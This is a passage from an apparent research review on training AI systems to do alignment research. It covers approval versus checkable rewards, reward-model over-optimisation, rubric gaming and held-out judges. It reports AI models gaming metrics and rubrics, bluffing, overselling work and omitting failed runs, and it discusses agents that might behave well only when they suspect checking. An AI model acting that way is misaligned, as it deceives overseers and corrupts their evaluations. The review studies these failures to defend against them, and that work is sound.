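In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a later essay written after he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith grants that nobody can directly test an argument that a future model won't kill everyone. But people can partly get around this by testing their judgement on similar claims. They can grade old forecasts whose outcomes they now know, and examine safety cases for deployments where less is at stake. He thinks people can't do even this in philosophy, especially ethics, because no outcome ever shows who was right.

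Suppose judges approve 200 low-stakes safety cases and all 200 systems turn out to be safe. That is good statistical evidence that the judges are wrong less than about 1.5% of the time on cases of that kind. The figure doesn't apply to a much more capable system unless its safety case is similar to the other 200, and judging that similarity is a hard-to-supervise task. The method is more convincing if capabilities grow in small steps. Griffin names whether they will as one of the underlying disagreements, along with how much people can learn about superhuman models from research on today's models.

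### Leike's position in 2026

Leike repeated in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. By January 2026 he had moved to Anthropic and was relying less on the general principle. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though his team's supervision research focused on them for much of 2025. He counts automated alignment research as one of these tasks.

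Leike doesn't think this has to stop the plan, because researchers can now measure progress in several areas. For example, one model can put another into situations that tempt it to misbehave, while a third scores what it does. In other areas, developers could write a detailed scoring guide, train a model on it, and revise the guide until it is hard to exploit. If models lack the taste to choose good ideas, they could try many, and people could then filter the results and have the models replicate the most interesting ones. But the people filtering the results would still have to judge them, and replication is better at exposing chance findings than flaws in an experiment's design.

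His goal is still limited to a system about as good at alignment research as people are. He expects researchers to understand what such a system is doing, since alignment is their field. This is more plausible than claiming that people can judge research at any level, but conceptual research remains hard to judge, and human experts already disagree about it.

In April, Leike wrote on X that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and that evaluating it takes research taste. He gave this as the reason for having Anthropic's automated researchers work on supervision first. Progress there would let them take on problems that people can supervise only weakly. This order is close to the one Carlsmith had recommended.

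Responding to Leike's January post, Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, argued that people can't separate the hard judgements from the rest of the work. A model that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and it isn't practical for people to check every such choice. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about automated red-teaming, in which a model searches for another model's failures. The model has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds, so the search is harder to check than it looks. Pfau also expects these choices to get worse as models move beyond work that people have done, because there will be fewer human examples to learn from and training on preferences will have more influence.

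Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) that, in his experience, AI systems often oversell their work and play down problems or leave them out, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. If a model leaves a failed run out of its write-up, a judge who reads only the write-up can't take the failure into account, even if it would have been obvious in the full results.

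## The case for training on checkable tasks instead

Instead of rewarding alignment proposals that nobody can judge reliably, a developer could train a model on tasks with known answers, such as proofs, programs and forecasts of events whose outcomes the developer already knows, and then ask the model for alignment proposals. This is outcome-based feedback, in which the reward depends on the result, so a persuasive defence of a wrong answer gets no reward. The plan works only if the model's skill carries over to alignment research and the model is as honest there as it was on tasks where the developer could catch a false answer.

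### Clymer's answer to "garbage in, garbage out"

Clymer defends a version of this plan in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Yudkowsky and Wentworth object that a model trained on people's verdicts, as in the foundation example, will repeat their mistakes. Clymer calls this objection "garbage in, garbage out".

Clymer's answer is to reward good research habits instead of agreeable conclusions. Someone who is wrong about a question may still notice whether an agent responds sensibly to evidence. His plan has roughly six steps:

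1. Agents get most of their skill from automatically generated tasks with known answers.
2. Developers then give them research questions, and judges score how they work, for example whether they change their minds when the evidence warrants it and whether they identify the important uncertainties.
3. Developers choose questions on which the judges have no strong opinions. Clymer suggests asking how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, as opposed to whether guns should be legal.
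4. Developers train several agents under slightly different conditions, which reduces the effect of any one judge's bias.
5. They test the agents on the past. They could withhold all training data from after 2020, then see whether the agents forecast events better than people do and rediscover the main results of alignment research from 2020 to 2025.
6. When the developers face a decision, such as whether to deploy a model, the agents do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, and give a joint answer.

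The second step still uses approval reward. Clymer warns that if developers are careless, it could turn into ordinary RLHF, with judges rewarding agents that agree with them. His plan depends on people being better at judging reasoning than conclusions. He would accept agents that keep some human biases, as long as they reach better conclusions than people would have reached on their own.

The plan also requires three things of the trained agents. First, their skill must extend to research much longer and harder than anything the judges scored. Clymer thinks developers should assume that it eventually will, because agents that can't handle complex tasks aren't yet catastrophically dangerous. Second, the agents must start out mostly earnest, like ordinary employees who try to do their jobs, without secretly pursuing high scores or power. Third, they must stay earnest as the research gets harder.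 Clymer imagines a varied population of agents that monitor one another and either fix problems or report them to people.

A skilled agent isn't necessarily an earnest one. It might learn a great deal about whether to abolish the minimum wage and still tell politicians whatever suits the prevailing ideology, because its training rewarded reasoning that looked reasonable to people. Clymer finds it plausible that agents will be badly sycophantic by default. He also accepts that an agent whose real goal is approval could look like a truth-seeker until telling the truth would lose it approval. Training on checkable tasks doesn't establish that an agent is trustworthy, so developers would first need other research to rule out such goals. This narrows the problem, because people would have to establish that a system of roughly human ability is trustworthy but wouldn't have to judge its best ideas.

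Testing the agents on past research doesn't establish it either, because an agent may behave well only when it suspects that someone knows the answer. One commenter argued that developers would have to keep agents from telling original research apart from work that people can evaluate, and that withholding enough knowledge to do this might severely limit the agents' abilities. Another objected that Clymer treats agents as either earnest or scheming, when many will have unclear or unstable goals. Clymer replied that people have such goals too, and that human institutions still tend to correct themselves over time. The second commenter answered that people have long experience with how human goals drift, but no experience with how an AI's goals might drift.

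A further comment distinguished deferring to AI researchers from merely using them. Agents that could do week-long machine-learning tasks but had no interesting ideas might still make safety work five to ten times faster, without anyone having to trust their judgement on the hardest questions.

### How far skill and honesty carry over

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a small open model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised mathematics problems while a program checked its final answers. Its score rose from 72% to 80% on a mathematics test and from 59% to 83% on a programming test, although its training included almost no programming. On open-ended requests, a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's 30% of the time, up from 4%. A copy trained on chat prompts with a reward model did about as well at mathematics and reached 61% on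 the open-ended requests. More checkable data didn't close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions also scored 30%.

Skill therefore carried over well between checkable subjects and less well to open-ended tasks. But the judge in the open-ended test was a language model that chose the answer it preferred, so the test measured approval. A model trained on checkable answers might win less often because its answers are worse, or only because it has had less practice at pleasing a judge.

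Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' skill at writing doesn't show that training on checkable tasks eventually improves everything, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and developers train on those judgements directly. Theoretical alignment research is a harder test, and *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, concludes that models still can't do it well, though they can do mathematics, programming and literature reviews.

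Checkable rewards can even teach dishonesty if the checker can confirm only some of the possible answers. In an experiment in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), a model had to decide whether a short program was correct. If it answered "buggy", it had to supply an input on which the program failed, and a checker tested that input. No test can prove that a program is correct, so the training rewarded every "correct" answer without checking it.

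Suppose "correct" earns b, a valid failing input earns r, and the model finds a valid one with probability p when it tries. On a buggy program, the false answer "correct" earns b for certain, while an honest attempt earns pr on average. Training should therefore favour honesty when

pr / b > 1

If the two rewards are equal and p is 0.7, bluffing earns more on average. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, using small models on programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. In six of the settings, runs with a ratio far enough below 1 ended in near-constant bluffing, while no run with a ratio above 1 did. Raising the reward for honest attempts worked only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, two programming models called about half of the correct programs buggy. On one version of the logic puzzles, a simple probe could still read the right answer from a bluffing model's activations,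 so the model hadn't lost the ability to tell which answer was right.

Claims in research reports have the same asymmetry. An agent can show that an experiment is flawed by pointing to the flaw, but no test can confirm that it has none. If training treats a report with no known flaws as a good report, it rewards a claim that nobody has verified.

Observations of larger models also suggest that honesty doesn't carry over automatically. The overselling that Greenblatt described for Redwood Research occurs mostly on tasks that a program can't easily check. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to score well) has led to much broader misbehaviour in models trained in production environments. He adds that this misbehaviour has so far always been easy for people to recognise.

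### Automated researchers scored on benchmarks

Anthropic has tried a more limited use of checkable results. Its automated alignment researchers are agents built on existing Claude models. They propose training methods, run them on other models and receive a score. The scores don't change the agents' own weights, so these experiments show what happens when proposals are selected by a measured score, but not what training on such scores would do to an AI researcher.

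The earlier experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only a less capable model's labels. This is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (trained model − weak supervisor) / (model trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

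If the supervisor labels 60% of examples correctly, a model trained on true labels gets 80%, and the new method gets 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the supervisor and the model trained on true labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents also gamed the metric in ways none of the researchers had predicted, such as changing one answer at a time and using the resulting scores to work out hidden test labels.

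The best method carried over to mathematics and programming datasets, but a second method carried over only to mathematics. When the researchers tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, covers ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

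Each method was scored on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

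The winning methods passed several tests of generalisation. On all ten problems, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations that Petri, the auditing tool, generated to provoke each failure, the chosen methods reduced bad behaviour in almost every comparison. But the failures didn't disappear. The best method for sycophancy closed only about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

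For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of them, no human idea both passed the capability check and made progress on every benchmark. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve their results.

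This is good evidence that agents can search cheaply for methods when results can be measured, but weak evidence that they have better ideas than people. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their submissions, whereas the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that picking the highest of that many noisy scores also inflates the result.

A benchmark score measures what a model did after training. An agent that describes its method persuasively gains nothing if the method fails, and here the agents had to write their descriptions before they saw any results. Plan A's daily schedule and confident tone would therefore not have raised its score. The scores still depend partly on approval, because language models grade the free-form answers in some of the benchmarks and the conversations in Petri. But they judge whether a model deceived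 someone or gave in to pressure, which is usually easier than judging whether a research plan is sound.

The score leaves out harm that the benchmarks don't measure. Instruction-following fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, but these drops passed the capability check because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. People also had to choose the ten problems and their benchmarks, and agents can't work on a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

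A higher score may not mean a safer model either. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking brought this down to 5.4, while the winner got 5.7, which is no better given the margin of error. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two problems, so they can't tell whether progress had stopped or just slowed.

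### Validating a substitute task

Bowkis and colleagues argue that success on checkable tasks can't show by itself that a model will do well on the research people want from it. They distinguish a true task from a training proxy, an easier task that stands in for it. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. A model that predicts these results well may understand what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't reliably measure honesty, success at predicting their results doesn't either. Someone has to evaluate the model's work on the true task to find out whether the skill carries over, but people use a proxy because nobody can do that reliably.

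One of Chen and colleagues' own experiments shows how misleading a proxy can be. They scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for resisting hidden malicious instructions, and the winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2% and −12% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second. The researchers discovered this because they had the other two benchmarks, but someone who trains a model to judge whether a safety argument holds for a much more capable system has no second benchmark.

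Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how training generalises to predict when a proxy will work, or get better at judging the true task. The second option again requires reliable judges, though perhaps only to validate the proxy rather than to supply every reward.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) offers a partial answer. It proposes replacing the single proxy with a large collection of requirements, each with its own test and pass mark, and keeping some of them out of training. For example, a self-driving car might have to stop fully at stop signs and avoid rare hazards, and doing better than necessary on ordinary roads couldn't make up for failing either. If the system also meets requirements it hasn't trained on, it has probably learned something more general than how to pass its training tests.

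They also calculate how many new requirements are enough. Suppose developers measure how badly a system violates its requirements on a scale from 0 to 1, and want to know how much worse it does on the whole population of requirements than on the ones used in training. With the simplest method, the number of new requirements that guarantees an estimate within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

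N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

Keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires an N of about 3,500. The formula covers the worst case, so a smaller N may be enough in practice. But Chen and colleagues had only one unseen benchmark per problem.

The guarantee also assumes that developers can draw the new requirements at random from the full set they care about. For alignment research, that set includes requirements on systems that don't exist yet, and nobody can sample those. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions is an open problem.

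Researchers can at least try proxies on questions that were once hard to judge and now have answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects completed after a model's training data ends, much as Clymer would keep alignment research from 2020 to 2025 out of the training data. They also suggest having novices oversee tasks that only experts can judge, with experts checking the results. Either test could expose a proxy that fails to carry over. But a proxy that passes has worked only on questions that people have settled, which may be easier to judge than those still open.

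## Whether a learned score keeps tracking the judge

When developers have no checkable substitute for a judge's ratings, they still have to train on those ratings, or in practice on a reward model's predictions of them. The predictions become less reliable as training goes on. Researchers can measure how soon this happens by asking the judge for more ratings and comparing them with the predictions.

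### How far training can go

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation before 2022 but had rarely measured it carefully, because human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model as the judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and recorded how the large model's scores changed.

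They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance from the starting model:

d = √KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of drift that many pipelines penalise. The simplest way to cover some distance is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The model's weights don't change, and the divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

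If R is the average gain in the judge's rating over the starting model, the results fit two formulas:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the rating rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

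Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n selection (invented values, with the spread of the judge's ratings set to 1). The gain peaks at 1.25 when d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 raises the distance to about 3.16 but lowers the gain to 1.16, even though the chosen answer gets a higher score from the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using real data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

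Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the judge's rating peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak rating at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects more capable models to exploit a reward model faster. But this finding rests on two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their law may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

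A penalty on drift didn't help in their experiments, except in the way that stopping earlier would. Fresh ratings should help more. If developers split the same distance into k equal rounds and update the reward model before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of

βd ln k

This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

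The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. Some methods adjust the language model directly on the judge's preferences, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, found that the same reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too.

The 2022 experiments gave no clean rule for how many ratings a developer needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

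√min(ln M, K)

Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation has no more information about the judge to draw on. Experiments tested how the peak rating depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter judge model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square root of ln M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak rating, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well.

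If the rule holds, it is discouraging for anyone relying on experts, because going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by a factor of only √2, or about 41%. At half an hour per comparison, an expert would need 500 hours for the first thousand and 500,000 hours, or 250 working years, for the million. However, a comparison records only which of two outputs is better. A written critique also gives the reasons, so developers may learn more from each hour of an expert's time.

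### Training Haiku to write experiment plans

Ye and Benton tested this on alignment research, in the public experiment closest to the training this report covers. They trained Haiku 4.5 on about 300 of their research ideas and tested it on the remaining 60 or so. Opus 4.5 served as the expert. Training directly on its scores produced an 18-point gain, and they measured each cheaper method by how much of that gain it recovered.

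The least expensive method used an untrained copy of Haiku 4.5 as the reward model, with the same grading instructions as the expert. The expert's scores rose along with the copy's at first, but began to fall within a few hundred training steps, at a point that varied a good deal between runs. The researchers had the expert score the plans every 50 to 100 steps, stopped training once its scores began to drop, and kept the last version from before the drop. This recovered 39% of the gap, or about 7 points. Without those checks, a developer wouldn't have known when to stop, so even this method needed the expert.

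Better instructions for the reward model didn't improve on this. Ye and Benton had Opus turn its critiques into a detailed scoring guide, and rewrote the guide during training. That recovered about 35%. Showing the reward model complete examples of the expert's grading and writing separate instructions for each research idea were both largely ineffective.

Changing the reward model's weights worked much better. The lighter of two versions recovered the whole gap. For this version, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,000 of the expert's gradings, each with a written critique, the reasoning behind the score and the score. Every 250 steps, they added 1,500 gradings of the latest plans.

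A companion experiment, in which a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, suggests that the written critiques matter. A reward model that learned only from the expert's numerical scores went wrong within 200 steps of each update, even with plenty of data. One that learned only from the critiques did as well as one that had both. A plausible reason is that many different faults can lead to a score of 62, while a critique identifies the fault.

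Over-optimisation was also hard to predict. Ye and Benton tried to forecast changes in the expert's score from how well the two graders agreed, but in the story experiment the forecasts were mostly positive even while the score was falling. Stories could suddenly become incoherent or far too long, and the expert's score then collapsed. The declines were sharper with the alignment plans. Ye and Benton found it difficult to undo the damage, so frequent checks are useful. In the runs that relied on instructions, each check used 100 new expert gradings. A human expert who took half an hour per plan would need 50 hours for one check.

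"Full recovery" here means that Opus 4.5 approved of the plans as much as it did after direct training on its scores. Nobody ran the experiments the plans proposed. Direct training eventually made the outputs too similar, so the researchers chose by hand where to stop it. They defined the gap by the score at that point, so the 100% mark isn't a natural maximum. They ran each method only once or twice. Opus and Haiku also come from the same developer, so Opus's standards may be easier for a reward model built on Haiku to learn than a human expert's.

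Running some of the plans would have been expensive but possible. Each had to fit into about a week of one person's work, with a computing budget of $30,000 a month. Running 20 plans written before training and 20 written after would take one researcher about nine months and cost up to about $280,000 in computing. Until someone does this, the experiment is good evidence that a reward model can keep tracking an expert's taste in alignment research, but it doesn't test whether following that taste leads to better research.

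### Research plans graded against a rubric

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did ask human experts, though about machine-learning research in general. Their reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. A language model extracted a research goal from each of 6,872 published papers, along with ten things that a good plan for that goal should contain. Another model, Qwen3-30B, then learned to write plans for these goals.

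The grader was a frozen copy of Qwen3-30B itself. It was given the rubric, but the model writing the plans was not, so grading was easier than writing. A plan satisfied a criterion only if the relevant part also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. In early runs the plans grew much longer because a longer plan touches on more criteria, so Goel and colleagues limited them to 750 words.

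The grader's scores rose throughout training. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that had helped select the goals and criteria but supplied none of the reward, scored the plans against the same rubrics. After about step 120, its scores stopped rising with the grader's. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers thought might be inflating the grader's scores, much as plan A's daily schedule might impress an expert. They kept the version of the trained model from step 100.

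Then 25 machine-learning experts compared this version's plans with the untrained model's on 100 goals. Three experts looked at each pair, with 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours.

| What the experts compared | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Usefulness overall | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
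| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The experts' average score rose modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Training on a reward that the model gave itself also improved its plans by the standards of human judges who had never influenced the training. On the last two criteria, though, the experts preferred the untrained model's plans, which they found clearer and less complicated.

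Claude Sonnet 4's grades had shown part of this problem. By those grades, the plans used money and effort less efficiently as training went on, while the Qwen grader scored them as improving on efficiency. Stopping at step 100 didn't solve the problem, because the overall score was still rising then despite this decline.

The experts didn't carry out the plans either, so the 73.4% for likely outcomes is a forecast. Some of the reward may also have been too easy to earn. In Goel and colleagues' published example, the first half of the rubric checks for requirements already stated in the research goal, which a plan can partly satisfy by repeating them. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, argue that this is a general weakness when the question and the criteria come from the same text. They took the question from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from its method and experiments,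 which cut the share of criteria that leaked into the question to 3.7%, compared with 12% to 34% in existing datasets.

### How models game a rubric

A rubric is still a fixed target, though it looks safer than a single score because anyone can read what it rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes gaming a rubric as overfitting, in which the model learns the quirks of one list of criteria instead of the quality the list stands for. Most of the 2026 experiments on this concern medical and scientific questions, but the same ways of gaming a rubric would also work on research plans.

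A model can raise its score by exploiting a grader that applies the criteria carelessly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had three much stronger models check the criteria that the grader had just begun to count as met. On medical questions, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't climb.

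The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer covered only some parts of a criterion. In the second, the grader inferred a point that the answer never made. In the third, the grader accepted a related point instead of the required one. For example, suppose a rubric for the chatbot experiment requires test prompts that match ordinary prompts in length and tone. A careless grader might pass plan A for matching length alone, for calling the prompts "comparable", or for explaining why prompt design matters.

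A careful grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the better grader, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things to include. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is hard to avoid, because people can list what a good answer should contain more easily than all the ways it could go wrong.

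Adding up rubric points into a single score causes further damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics, which raised its score on that kind of rubric from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Edits to an untrained model's answers showed why such responses scored well. Naming an additional item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

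The same thing could happen with an experiment plan. If one of a rubric's ten equally weighted criteria is the control that plan A lacks, the plan loses a tenth of the reward, even though the omission may make the result meaningless. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit only when the whole group is met. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also names conditions that void a group, raised the physicians' score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

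Models learn to exploit some weaknesses in a grader much sooner than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start earlier when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. Six cases are few, but they suggest a problem for grading research plans. Good plans are usually detailed and carefully justified, so if a grader gives too much credit for these features, that bias may be among the first a model exploits.

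Changing the target during training helps somewhat. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut could raise the score every time. On science questions, a stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak in the ordinary run and 16 to 18 points in the two runs with random omission. The peaks were about equally high in all three runs, so the method slowed the decline more than it improved the best version.

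### Judges kept out of training

The researchers found most of these problems by using a held-out judge, one whose scores never enter the reward. Training favours whatever the training judge scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. If the held-out judge makes different mistakes, exploiting the training judge's mistakes doesn't raise the held-out score. Suppose a trained model writes 100 flawed plans that the training judge approves, and the held-out judge misses 30% of flaws. The held-out judge will catch about 70 of the plans if its misses are independent of the training judge's, but none if it misses the same flaws.

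A held-out judge can be useful even if it is wrong about the absolute level of quality. In the main medical run of Yang and colleagues, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. They treat this divergence as the warning sign and ignore the size of the gap, because a constant difference in strictness could explain the gap but not why one score fell while the other rose. They accept that the divergence could still mislead if the stronger judge's errors changed as the model's writing changed.

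The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per word, so it graded only every 20 steps and supplied none of the reward. This limited use also makes its weaknesses harder to exploit. Using its grades to choose the best of a dozen saved versions applies less than 4 bits of selection, too little for a model to learn much about those weaknesses. The protection weakens if a developer keeps adjusting the reward model and the rubric until the held-out judge's grades are high enough, because the whole process then optimises for that judge as well.

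Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In training with the weak grader, it stopped shrinking at around the time the strong judges' scores peaked. The signal shows when a model has stopped learning from a rubric, but it can't show whether the rubric omits something.

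Held-out judges can fail in the same way. When the three strong models used the rubric in the medical run, they overlooked what it left out and approved of answers that they judged worse without it. So a validation judge should differ from the training judge in its instructions as well as its identity. In particular, it should sometimes judge the work as a whole, without the rubric.

Independence is harder to arrange for the most capable models. Ye and Benton, like Goel and colleagues, could use a model stronger than the one they were training. A developer training the strongest model can't, and Goel and colleagues say that human experts would then have to do the checking during development. Their study took 225 hours to compare two versions of one model. Repeating it at ten points in a training run would take 2,250 hours, more than a year of one expert's working time.

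Relying on human experts also leaves open the second gap, between a judge's rating and a plan's true quality. Gao and colleagues named this gap, between labels and what people want, as the main limitation of their work, because their law describes only how a reward model departs from its labels.

One alternative is to predict results instead of ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model trained to propose AI experiments gets its reward from a second model that predicts how each experiment would turn out, because running them all would cost too much. This predictor can also be wrong, for example by forecasting large gains for a proposal that repeats an earlier one. The reward therefore ranks repeats below every valid new proposal. Developers can check the predictor's forecasts by running a sample of the experiments, at least when they can measure the results.

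## Whether expert approval predicts good research

Nobody carried out the plans that Ye and Benton's grader scored, or the ones that Goel and colleagues' experts compared. To measure the gap between a judge's rating and a plan's true quality, someone has to carry out the plan after the judge rates it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 ideas about prompting language models carried out. People had written 19, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Experts had rated all 43 from the text alone in an earlier study.

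The 43 researchers who tested the ideas each chose topics they knew and received a randomly chosen idea on one of them. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers and code. Four or five of them reviewed each project.

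| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone carried them out, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. The researchers received ideas at random, so this fall doesn't come from picking top-rated ideas, which usually disappoint a little because luck contributed to their ratings.

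Ratings were also a poor guide to individual ideas. The correlation between expected effectiveness and effectiveness after the experiments was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the more exciting ideas tended to end up with lower scores. With so few ideas, a true correlation of about 0.5 is still possible, and noise in the ratings pulls the measured figures toward zero. Selecting plans by rating would work much better at that higher correlation. If ratings and quality follow bell curves, the top-rated of 1,000 plans is on average 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical plan at a correlation of 0.5, but only 0.55 better at 0.17.

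Reviewers who saw only the text often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed unsuitable metrics, missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements. Some attractive features turned out to be impractical. One AI plan got high excitement scores largely because it proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the grader instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped human evaluation from six AI ideas and no human ones, though leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions. Another AI plan relied on a dataset that didn't exist.

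The study is stronger evidence that experts overrated the AI ideas than that the AI ideas were worse. When each idea is counted once, the final difference between AI and human ideas wasn't significant on any measure. Researchers also spent more time on each human idea (about 113 hours) than on each AI idea (94). Like the initial scores, the final scores came from reviewers, who had more information this time but could still have missed a flaw. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that hadn't been trained on these ratings. A current model may write ideas that hold up better, but training on the ratings could widen the gap between initial and final scores.

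*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a smaller test that compared ideas researchers had carried out with untested rewrites. A judge who read only the text preferred the rewrite in 10 of 26 pairs, and access to the literature didn't prevent this. Some of those 10 rewrites may really have been better.

### How often safety researchers agree

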